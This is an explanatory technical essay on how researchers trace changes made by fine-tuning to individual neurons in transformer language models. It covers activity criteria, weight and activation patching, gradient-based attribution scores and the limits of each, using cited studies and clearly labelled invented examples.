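# Tracing what fine-tuning changed to specific neurons: methods, evidence and limits

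## Neurons, fine-tuning and the question of where a change lies

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and trains it further on a smaller, more specialized body of data, which changes how it behaves. The fine-tuned model may follow instructions, refuse to help with weapons or write in a house style. Sometimes it also gives bad advice on subjects the new data never covered, which the developer did not intend. The two versions share an architecture, so researchers can run both on the same text and look for internal parts that behave differently. They often find a few neurons that were inactive before fine-tuning and now fire on the prompts where the new behaviour appears.

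Even if such a report is accurate, it leaves open how the neurons relate to the new behaviour. They may produce it, or they may only respond to it, downstream of whatever does produce it. They may also be the most visible part of a slight shift across hundreds of thousands of neurons, or be unrelated to the behaviour. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what a neuron does in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It also requires a fixed point of comparison. Here, "base model" means the network before the training being studied, even if that network had already been fine-tuned.

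### What a neuron does

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries. This vector is the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

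$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. Because each step adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum: the token's starting vector plus whatever every component wrote along the way. The model computes its next-token prediction from that sum, so one can ask how much a given component put into it.

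Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there to the current token's stream. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position by itself. It projects the stream into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and projects the result back down. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write this as a sum over the coordinates of the hidden layer:

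$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

A neuron is one of those coordinates, identified by its layer and its index $i$. The dot product of its weight vector $k_i$ with the incoming stream $x$ measures how well $x$ matches $k_i$. The resulting number, $m_i$, is the neuron's activation on that token. A second weight vector, the value vector $v_i$, has the same length as the residual stream. The neuron can add only multiples of $v_i$ to the stream, and $m_i$ sets the multiple.

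This reading of the formula owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, picked ten neurons at random from each layer, and found the 25 passages in the training text that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. The patterns included passages ending in the word "substitutes" for a neuron in the first layer and passages about television shows for one in the last. The value vectors could also be partly interpreted. Multiplying $v_i$ by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores ranks possible next words by how strongly the neuron promotes them. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activated that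 neuron most strongly.

That example was hand-picked. Geva and colleagues checked whether the word each neuron promoted most matched the next word of the passage that activated it most strongly. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to only 3.5% in higher layers, though random guessing would give 0.0004%. Neurons also rarely act alone. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had a non-zero activation, and in at least about 68% of cases the top word in the layer's combined output was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

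Many current models use a slightly different block. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced the first projection with the product of two, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) counts PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that took up one such variant. With gating, the activation becomes

$$m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,(w_i\cdot x)$$

with a second weight vector $w_i$. The output is still a sum of value vectors, so the definition of a neuron survives. What gating upsets is the idea of a neuron being on or off. In the older design with $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, an activation is zero or positive, and "does it fire?" has a plain answer. In a gated block $w_i\cdot x$ can be large and negative, and then the neuron pushes the stream hard in the direction opposite to $v_i$.

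Yang and colleagues found negative average activations in 87% of the neurons of GPT-2 Medium, an older ungated model, and in almost exactly half of those in three gated models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They attribute this to smooth choices of $\sigma$ that let small negative values through. For the gated models, the second factor seems the likelier cause, since it has no built-in bias toward either sign. Either way, anyone counting newly active neurons first has to define "active".

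Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, in 34 layers of 10,240. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) searched these neurons for ones linked to false answers. (The documentation of Google's Gemma library gives the same dimensions.) Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. Since every neuron has a separate activation at every token, a 200-token answer from Gemma 3 4B involves about 70 million activations. Among so many neurons, some will differ between two versions of a model after almost any training.

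The formula also shows how a neuron's behavior can change. Training may alter $k_i$ or $w_i$, so that the neuron responds to different inputs, or $v_i$, so that it writes a different output when it fires. The neuron's own weights may also stay the same while earlier layers send it a different $x$, which can make it start firing. In the models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned, the value vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity 0.99), but activations had shifted throughout the MLP blocks.

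### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and the responses the model should give. Training raises the probability of each response token given the text before it, treating both the style and the content of the response as correct.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons. Its most popular form for studies of this kind, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

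$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one, measured against the reference model. $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is kept close to the reference.

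In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Each update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. Because nobody writes a target response in advance, training can reinforce any behavior that scores well.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which weights are trained, and can be used with supervised, preference or reinforcement training. It freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition $BA$, the product of two matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. An MLP matrix in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 × 10,240 entries, or about 26 million. A rank-16 addition to it has 204,800 trainable parameters, less than 1% as many.

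In all of these procedures, the training signal depends on the tokens that the model produces or the probabilities it gives them, and gradient descent changes whichever trainable weights improve the result. The procedures don't target particular neurons, so researchers have to find out afterwards where the changes are.

### Why a neuron need not stand for one concept

A list of neurons is easiest to interpret when each neuron has one meaning, but few neurons in language models seem to. Annotators working with Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of those patterns may be variants of one theme, but researchers also find neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. They call these neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that intervening on the neuron's activation affect the behaviour tied to each concept.

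Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make it harder to compare two models. For example, a neuron that responds to both insults and cooking instructions might have a higher average activation after fine-tuning on recipes. A researcher who knew only about its response to insults would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model ruder.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with some interference between them. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that each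 is absent most of the time, because they are then seldom present together.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on synthetic data to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

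The same work gives a reason for looking at neurons. One could rotate the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically with different coordinates. A single coordinate of the residual stream therefore has no particular meaning. The same rotation would not work in the hidden layer of the MLP block, because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons but does not force them to.

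If features lie along directions that cut across neurons, a change might lie in a direction rather than in specific neurons. Researchers often find such a direction by subtracting the average residual stream on one set of prompts, such as harmless requests, from the average on another, such as harmful ones. They then add the resulting vector $r$ to the stream, or remove it, to see whether the behaviour changes. Every neuron whose value vector has some component along $r$ can write to that direction, so one direction may account for a behaviour even when thousands of neurons contribute to it. The direction may also be only one of several structures that can steer the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out for refusal.

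Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for many directions at once, without labelled prompts. An SAE is a second, much simpler network, which learns to reconstruct the activation vectors of the language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give its first half as

$$f=g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the vector to reconstruct, $g$ is a nonlinear function and $f$ is usually a much longer vector than $x$. The second half rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of $f$ as the weights, and training favours solutions in which nearly all of those entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and its direction usually spreads over many neurons.

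People often find latents easier to label than neurons, but the reconstruction is imperfect and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret, and one concept may split across several latents. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons work just as well for tracing how a model performs a task when they are scored in a better way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a related claim in its title. Researchers still disagree about whether the right unit is the neuron, attention head, latent or direction, and a change that looks concentrated in one kind of unit may look spread out in another.

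### Three claims in one report

A researcher who reports newly firing neurons may be claiming any of three things, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the neuron changed, meaning that its activation on the same text differs between the base model and the fine-tuned model by more than a stated amount. This measurement alone supports no conclusion about behaviour. It is also ambiguous if each model is run on its own output instead of a shared text, because the fine-tuned model writes different words. A neuron that responds to those words will fire more often even if it did not help produce them.

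A stronger claim is that the neuron contributes to the new behaviour, meaning the behaviour would be weaker if the neuron had not changed. Researchers can get direct evidence by replacing the neuron's activation and measuring the behaviour again. They can replace it with zero or an average (ablation), or with the neuron's activation in the base model (patching).

The strongest claim is that the behaviour is located in that neuron, or in a small set of them. This requires that the set account for most of the change and that no other set account for it equally well. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that support the same behaviour. Cavus and colleagues found a version of this problem when they repeated a published search for hallucination neurons. The neurons they selected predicted false answers and had a small causal effect, but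 the search had left out close correlates of most of them elsewhere in the network.

One neuron can contribute far more than any other to a change made by fine-tuning, even when most of the change lies elsewhere. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a behavioural score by 10 points, of which one neuron supplies 1 point and 3,000 others supply 0.003 each. (This assumes that the effects simply add up, which they may not in a real network.) The one neuron ranks first, with more than 300 times the effect of any other, and returning it to its old activation lowers the score by one point every time, but the other nine points remain.

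## What it means for a neuron to be newly active

A neuron is newly active if it passes some test of activity in the fine-tuned model and fails the same test in the base model. Researchers use several such tests, which can pick out different neurons from the same recorded activations. A count of newly active neurons therefore means little unless it is reported with the test, the cut-off and the text used.

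### Criteria for activity

Firing frequency is the simplest measure. A researcher runs the model over $T$ tokens and takes the share on which the neuron's activation is above zero:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[m_i(t)>0]$$

The neuron counts as active if its firing frequency $p_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) uses the same activation cutoff of zero to compare general-purpose models with their medical versions. Frequency ignores size, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 50. In a gated block it can also ignore sign, if the researcher records only $\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$ and leaves out the factor that multiplies it. A neuron that adds a large negative multiple of its value vector may then count as firing.

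Average activation takes size into account, though positive and negative values cancel unless one averages absolute values. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives a version, taken from Sokar and colleagues, that divides a neuron's average absolute activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|m_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|m_j|}$$

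where $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Because of the denominator, a neuron can stop being dormant without changing at all, if the rest of its layer grows quieter.

A researcher interested in one behaviour may care more about selectivity, the difference between a neuron's average activation on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests. This measure excludes neurons that fire on everything. However, it can make a neuron look like a new detector of harmful requests even though its response to them hasn't changed. This happens when the neuron fires equally on both kinds of prompt in the base model, then stops firing on the harmless ones after fine-tuning.

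Other studies rank the neurons by one of these measures and keep the top of the list, say the first 200 or the top 1%. Because the list has a fixed length, a neuron can enter only if another leaves, and any difference between the two models' lists produces "new" neurons. Using selectivity as the measure, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that the top 200 neurons in a base model and in its instruction-tuned version overlapped by only 8% to 29% across tasks that included refusal. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) describes both a fixed percentile and a variable-length list, which adds neurons until they account for a given share of the model's total firing. The variable-length list grows when firing spreads over more neurons.

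The last criterion is contribution to the output, measured most simply by the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, $|m_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$. If a particular direction $r$ matters for the behaviour, the better measure is the contribution along it, $m_i\,(v_i\cdot r)$. A neuron with a large activation can still score low on both measures if its value vector is short, and it scores zero on the second if its value vector is at right angles to $r$. A high score on either measure doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's output, because later layers may not use what it adds or may cancel it.

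The criterion used to select neurons affects which ones are found. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) classified neurons by their function in a state-tracking task and compared them with the neurons that had the largest activations. About 80% of these strongly activated neurons were also in the set classified by function, but they made up only a quarter of that set.

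### An example with a 5% threshold

Suppose one researcher counts a neuron as active if it fires on at least 5% of tokens, and another requires an average activation of at least 0.1. The table shows three invented neurons before and after fine-tuning. Each has an activation of zero when it does not fire.

| Neuron | Tokens on which it fires | Activation when it fires | Average activation | New by frequency? | New by average? |
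|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% → 6% | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.02 → 0.03 | Yes | No |
| B | 30% → 90% | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.15 → 0.45 | No | No |
| C | 3% → 3% | 1 → 20 | 0.03 → 0.60 | No | Yes |

Neuron B's firing frequency changed by far the most, but neither researcher calls it new, because it was already active in the base model. One of them calls neuron A new on very little evidence: in a 200-token text, it fired on 8 tokens before fine-tuning and 12 after. Neuron A would no longer count as new if the threshold were moved to 7%, and neuron B would count as new if it were moved to 50%.

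A count of newly active neurons can miss most of what fine-tuning did, especially if fine-tuning mainly made already active neurons fire more. Researchers can guard against this by publishing activation values for both the base and fine-tuned models, along with the count at several thresholds. The same caution applies to latents that look new in a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

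### Why an activation changes

The activation of a gated neuron depends only on its input weights, $k_i$ and $w_i$, and on the incoming vector $x$. A change in activation therefore has three possible causes: new input weights, a different $x$ because earlier layers changed, or a different $x$ because each model is processing its own output.

A neuron can fire much more often after fine-tuning just because the model writes different text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in a response rose from 1.3 to 13. A neuron that fires only on those words would fire almost four times as often per token, even if its own weights and everything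 upstream had stayed the same.

The remedy is to have both models read the same text, without generating anything, and to record their activations at every token. Any remaining difference must then come from the weights. Zhu and colleagues did this with the original model's responses to 90 competition problems. Qwen3 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and they measured how far the trained model had shifted along the direction separating these two modes. Even on the same text, the trained model in its direct mode had moved along that direction by 56% of the distance between the two modes.

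The two modes share the same weights and differ only in a few tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. If so few tokens can make that much difference, a comparison also needs to keep the template fixed. The result may also depend on which model wrote the text. The base model's text may contain no instance of the new behaviour, in which case nothing in it would activate the neurons involved. The fine-tuned model's text does contain the behaviour, but the base model's neurons may activate when it reads that text even if it would be unlikely to write anything similar. Using both kinds of text shows whether the choice affects the result.

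A researcher can separate the effect of changed weights from that of changed input by copying the neuron's weights from one model to the other. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 0 in the base model and 2.0 in the fine-tuned model on the same token. Copying only its new $k_i$ and $w_i$ into the base model leaves its input $x$ the same, because nothing upstream has changed. If the activation rises to 0.1, the new weights alone account for little of the increase. Putting the old weights back into the fine-tuned model shows the effect of the changed input alone, which might be an activation of 1.5. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both the weights and the input have changed.

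*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole MLP block. It defines the effect of fine-tuning as the difference between the new and old blocks' outputs on one fixed input. As *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) points out, the input is rarely fixed in a real fine-tuned model, because updating several layers at once changes the inputs to the later ones.

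In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied one neuron's weights at a time from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base versions, keeping the prompt fixed. They measured how much of the gap between the tuned and base models this closed along an internal direction associated with following the instruction. They then repeated the measurement, copying the neuron's activation instead of its weights.

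For an instruction to answer in capital letters, the two rankings overlapped little. Copying weights favoured neurons in early layers, while copying activations favoured attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Some units evidently matter because of what they pass on, even though little of the change is in their own weights. Sun and colleagues copied a neuron's value vector along with its input weights, so their score measures more than what caused its activation to change. In a separate test, though, rankings based on either set of input weights matched the full ranking much better than one based on the value vectors.

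Zhu and colleagues made a related split in their reinforcement-trained model. They looked at the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, which in an MLP block contain the value vectors. More than 99% of the change in what these matrices wrote came from the old weights acting on new inputs, and under 1% came directly from the update to the matrices. In an MLP block, those inputs are the neurons' activations, so the activations changed much more than the value vectors did, as Yang and colleagues also found. The result does not explain why the activations changed.

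Zhu and colleagues expect any small update to a large network to have a small direct effect in each layer, which then changes the input to every later layer. When they applied only the updates to the writing matrices, accuracy on the competition problems still rose from 0.19 to 0.25. The full update raised it to 0.43.

### New neurons after instruction tuning

In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked directly for newly active neurons. They compared LLaMA-2 (in two sizes), Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-MoE with their chat or instruction-tuned versions. They used 1,200 instructions, 200 in each of six categories: classification, code, general questions, open-ended generation, mathematics and summarization. Half the instructions came from existing datasets and half from another language model.

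For each instruction, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each neuron fired across its tokens. They pooled the neurons from all layers and called those that fired most often instruction-specific neurons. They compared two lists of these neurons using the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists have equal length, a similarity of $J$ means that a share $(1-J)/(1+J)$ of the second list is new. The last column below gives this share for the figures they report.

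| Model | Jaccard similarity before and after, across the six categories | Approximate share of the list that is new |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.56–0.62 | 23–28% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.51–0.59 | 26–32% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38–0.43 | 40–45% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.44–0.59 | 26–39% |

On two example instructions, one for code and one for mathematics, LLaMA-2-7B's newly active neurons were mainly in its early and late layers. Zhang and colleagues link the early ones to parsing the instruction and the late ones to producing the output. They conclude that newly active neurons and refined existing ones together improve the model's responses.

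The comparison is correlational, so it does not show that the new neurons help the chat model follow instructions. Nobody switched them off, or returned them to their old activations, to see whether the model followed instructions less well. The layer pattern may also reflect where the listed neurons already were. In LLaMA-2, the early and late layers held most of them before fine-tuning, so most of the turnover would probably occur there whatever the new neurons did.

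The cut-off is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues describe it in words as a top percentile, but their formula compares each frequency with a fixed number $\epsilon$, and they give no value for it. A percentile would select the same number of neurons in both models, apart from ties, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the number of such neurons rose after fine-tuning. Ties may be common on short texts. One of their instructions, "Who was the first female presenter of Blue Peter?", is only about ten tokens long, so frequencies on it can take only about eleven values, and firing on one more token raises a neuron's frequency by about ten percentage points.

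### Stable rankings, changing lists

Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (experts) and a router sends every token to a few of them. Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 between how often each expert was used before and after fine-tuning, which is far steadier than one would expect from the neuron lists. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can look just as steady under a different measure.

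They scored each neuron by its contribution. With $g(t)$ for the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert on token $t$ (zero if the token goes elsewhere), the score is

$$I_i=\Big(\sum_t \big[g(t)\,m_i(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert v_i\rVert$$

Some causal evidence supports the score. In six models, Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores on code, and results on two programming benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered results on any of nine benchmarks by more than about 16 points. This shows that the models need the high-scoring neurons, but not that fine-tuning changed those neurons in a way that matters.

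Zhou and colleagues fed identical tokens to successive releases of two open models, OLMoE and Instella. They ranked the neurons within each layer for eleven kinds of text and correlated the ranks before and after each training stage. The median correlation between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. It was above 0.99 at every later stage, including preference optimisation. By comparison, the average correlation between OLMoE's first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.34. By this measure, fine-tuning largely preserved the order of the neurons, and most of the reordering it did cause happened in the supervised stage.

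These correlations seem to conflict with lists that lose a quarter or more of their members, but the two statistics describe different things. A rank correlation covers every neuron in the layer, most of which are nowhere near the top. An OLMoE layer has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons, or $n=65{,}536$ in all, and a top-1% list has $k=655$ places. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

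where $d_i$ is the number of places neuron $i$ moves. Imagine that the whole top list changes places with 655 neurons from the middle of the ranking, and nothing else moves. Then $2k$ neurons each move about $n/2$ places, and $\rho\approx 1-3k/n=0.97$. That equals the median for OLMoE, although not one of the original top neurons is still on the list.

OLMoE very probably did not change like that. More realistically, every neuron shifted a little, and those near the cut-off crossed it in both directions. If the two rankings behave like correlated normal variables, about a quarter of a top-1% list would be new at a correlation of 0.97 (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6), and about half at 0.85. The overlaps that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-7B could therefore come from a model whose overall ranking hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues used different models and a different criterion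 from the OLMoE study, so this shows only that the two studies are compatible.

The list of top neurons also changes with the documents used, even without any training. Zhou and colleagues listed the top 6.25% of neurons in the same unchanged model for two sets of 64 documents on the same subject, and the lists shared 58% to 74% of their neurons. When the subjects differed, the lists shared only 15% to 24%. A neuron that looks new on one set of prompts may therefore not look new on the next, and this risk is greatest where fine-tuning changed little. In Instella, the changes in neurons' importance within their experts between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation had a median correlation of only 0.15 between two separate sets of documents. Among the largest 1% of those changes, 57% went in the same direction on both sets.

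## Ranking candidate neurons, and what a high rank does not show

Comparing two models on the same text can reveal thousands of neurons with different activations. Testing each neuron directly, by replacing its activation and measuring the result, takes at least one model run per neuron, or at least 348,160 runs per prompt for Gemma 3 4B. Researchers therefore score all the neurons with a method that needs less computation, then directly test only the highest-ranked ones. The score they choose largely determines which neurons they test.

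### Scores from activations

The simplest score is the average change in activation when both models read the same $T$ tokens:

$$\Delta m_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[m_i^{\mathrm{ft}}(t)-m_i^{\mathrm{base}}(t)\big]$$

Sorting neurons by the absolute change in their activation puts the most changed neurons first. However, neurons with large activations can reach the top through a small proportional change, and the score doesn't measure what each neuron writes to the residual stream.

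With a behaviour direction $r$ of length 1, a researcher can instead rank neurons by their projected contribution, the change in what each one writes along $r$:

$$c_i=\Delta m_i\,(v_i\cdot r)$$

This score treats $v_i$ as fixed, which is reasonable when fine-tuning has barely changed the value vectors. The scores of all the neurons in a layer then add up to the change in the MLP block's output along $r$, so we can calculate each neuron's share. Studies of toxicity rely on this property. However, the score covers only what a neuron writes directly along $r$, so a neuron that acts by changing what a later layer does can score zero.

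A third approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the behaviour is present. A sparse probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_n(w\cdot m^{(n)}+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

where $m^{(n)}$ holds the activations on example $n$, $y_n$ is $+1$ if the example shows the behaviour and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the candidates, ranked by the size of their weights. The search for hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues repeated used a probe of this kind. When two neurons carry the same information, the probe gains little from using both and may drop one, so a zero weight doesn't mean that a neuron is uninvolved.

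A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of its ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by giving one probe the ranking produced by another. They used probes to predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender from the 768 coordinates of word representations in multilingual BERT, an older model. (They call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates belong to the residual stream and are not hidden units of an MLP block.) In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer they tested, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. One of the probes succeeded partly by memorising which words had which label.

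Antverg and Belinkov also found that the coordinates from which a probe can read a property are not always the ones the model uses. They shifted the highest-ranked coordinates towards the average for a different value of the property, such as the other gender, and checked whether the model's predicted word changed accordingly. Ranking coordinates by the difference in their averages usually did worse than the other methods on probe accuracy, but it was generally the best at picking coordinates for this intervention. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting this ranking's top 50 coordinates produced the same word in a different form in 37% of cases, while setting them to zero never did.

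### Gradient scores

Gradient scores avoid the need for a separate classifier by using the model's own later layers. The researcher first picks a behaviour score $S$ that can be computed from the output, such as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the derivative of $S$ with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying by the change in activation gives

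$$\hat\Delta_i=\Delta m_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_i}$$

When the derivative is taken in the base model, this product estimates how much $S$ would change if only neuron $i$ had its fine-tuned activation. For a longer text, one computes the product at each token and sums the results. Researchers mostly use this method, called attribution patching, to compare two prompts in one model, but the formula is the same when the second set of activations comes from another model. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs and the output is sensitive to that difference.

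The derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, and fine-tuning may have moved the activation a long way. Integrated gradients average the derivative over the whole path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\Delta m_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_i}\bigg|_{m_i=m_i^{\mathrm{base}}+\alpha\Delta m_i}d\alpha$$

If only neuron $i$ moves along the path, this equals the true effect of replacing its activation. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few points (Arora and colleagues used ten). They also often move many neurons together to save time, which makes each neuron's score depend partly on the others.

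*RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the derivative with that of a simplified network and needs only one backward pass. The version that Arora and colleagues applied to single neurons treats the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and part of each nonlinearity as constants. Where the model multiplies two signals, as in a gated MLP block, this version gives each signal half the credit, which keeps the total score the same from layer to layer. The simplification affects only the backward pass, so the model's output doesn't change.

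### An example in which three scores disagree

The table shows three invented neurons. Neuron D has the largest change in activation, neuron E the largest projected contribution and neuron F the largest gradient score.

| Neuron | Activation, base → fine-tuned | Change $\Delta m_i$ | $v_i\cdot r$ | Projected contribution | $\partial S/\partial m_i$ | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
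| D | 1.0 → 5.0 | **4.0** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.5 → 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| F | 0.2 → 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 | **0.40** |

Neuron D's value vector is almost at right angles to the behaviour direction, and the output hardly depends on the neuron. Neuron E writes strongly along that direction, but later layers cancel much of what it writes. Neuron F writes little along the direction but affects the output through a later layer.

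Neuron F has a higher gradient score than neuron E, but a direct test may reverse their order. Suppose neuron F's effect levels off, so that the derivative falls steadily from 0.50 at its base activation to 0.02 at its fine-tuned one. The average derivative along the path is then 0.26, and the true effect is $0.8\times0.26=0.208$. If neuron E's effect is linear, its true effect equals its gradient score of 0.24, which is larger than neuron F's.

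### When gradient scores mislead

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a warning sign for such cases. For a single neuron, the largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac12 S''(\Delta m_i)^2$, where $S''$ is the second derivative of the behaviour score. Dividing its size by that of the gradient score gives

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{|S''|\,(\Delta m_i)^2}{2\,|\hat\Delta_i|}$$

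A value of $\tilde R_i$ near zero suggests that the gradient score is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the score. For neuron F, $S''=-0.6$ and $\tilde R_i=0.48$. Researchers can compute $\tilde R_i$ without running the direct test, then correct only the doubtful scores.

Zhang and Wang found that the error in these estimates comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the neuron's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. Their correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on that model.

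Some errors hide important units completely. *AtP* (2024) describes how this can happen when attention weights are so close to their limits that the gradient almost vanishes, or when large positive and negative effects cancel out. It proposes a fix for each problem and recommends directly testing random groups of low-scoring units to see what the ranking missed.

The top of a gradient ranking seems more dependable than the rest. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with direct patching on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B and found strong agreement on which heads had large effects, but weaker agreement on the full order. The comparison covered only one model, which has far fewer heads than neurons, so the result may not hold for neuron rankings.

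Results for neurons are less reassuring. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used integrated gradients and relevance patching to score neurons in five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each method, they took the top 10% of neurons on each of 1,000 examples per task, then kept those that ranked that high on at least half of the examples. The two methods' sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16. With either method, only about 4% of the top neurons for a typical example were in the set for the whole task.

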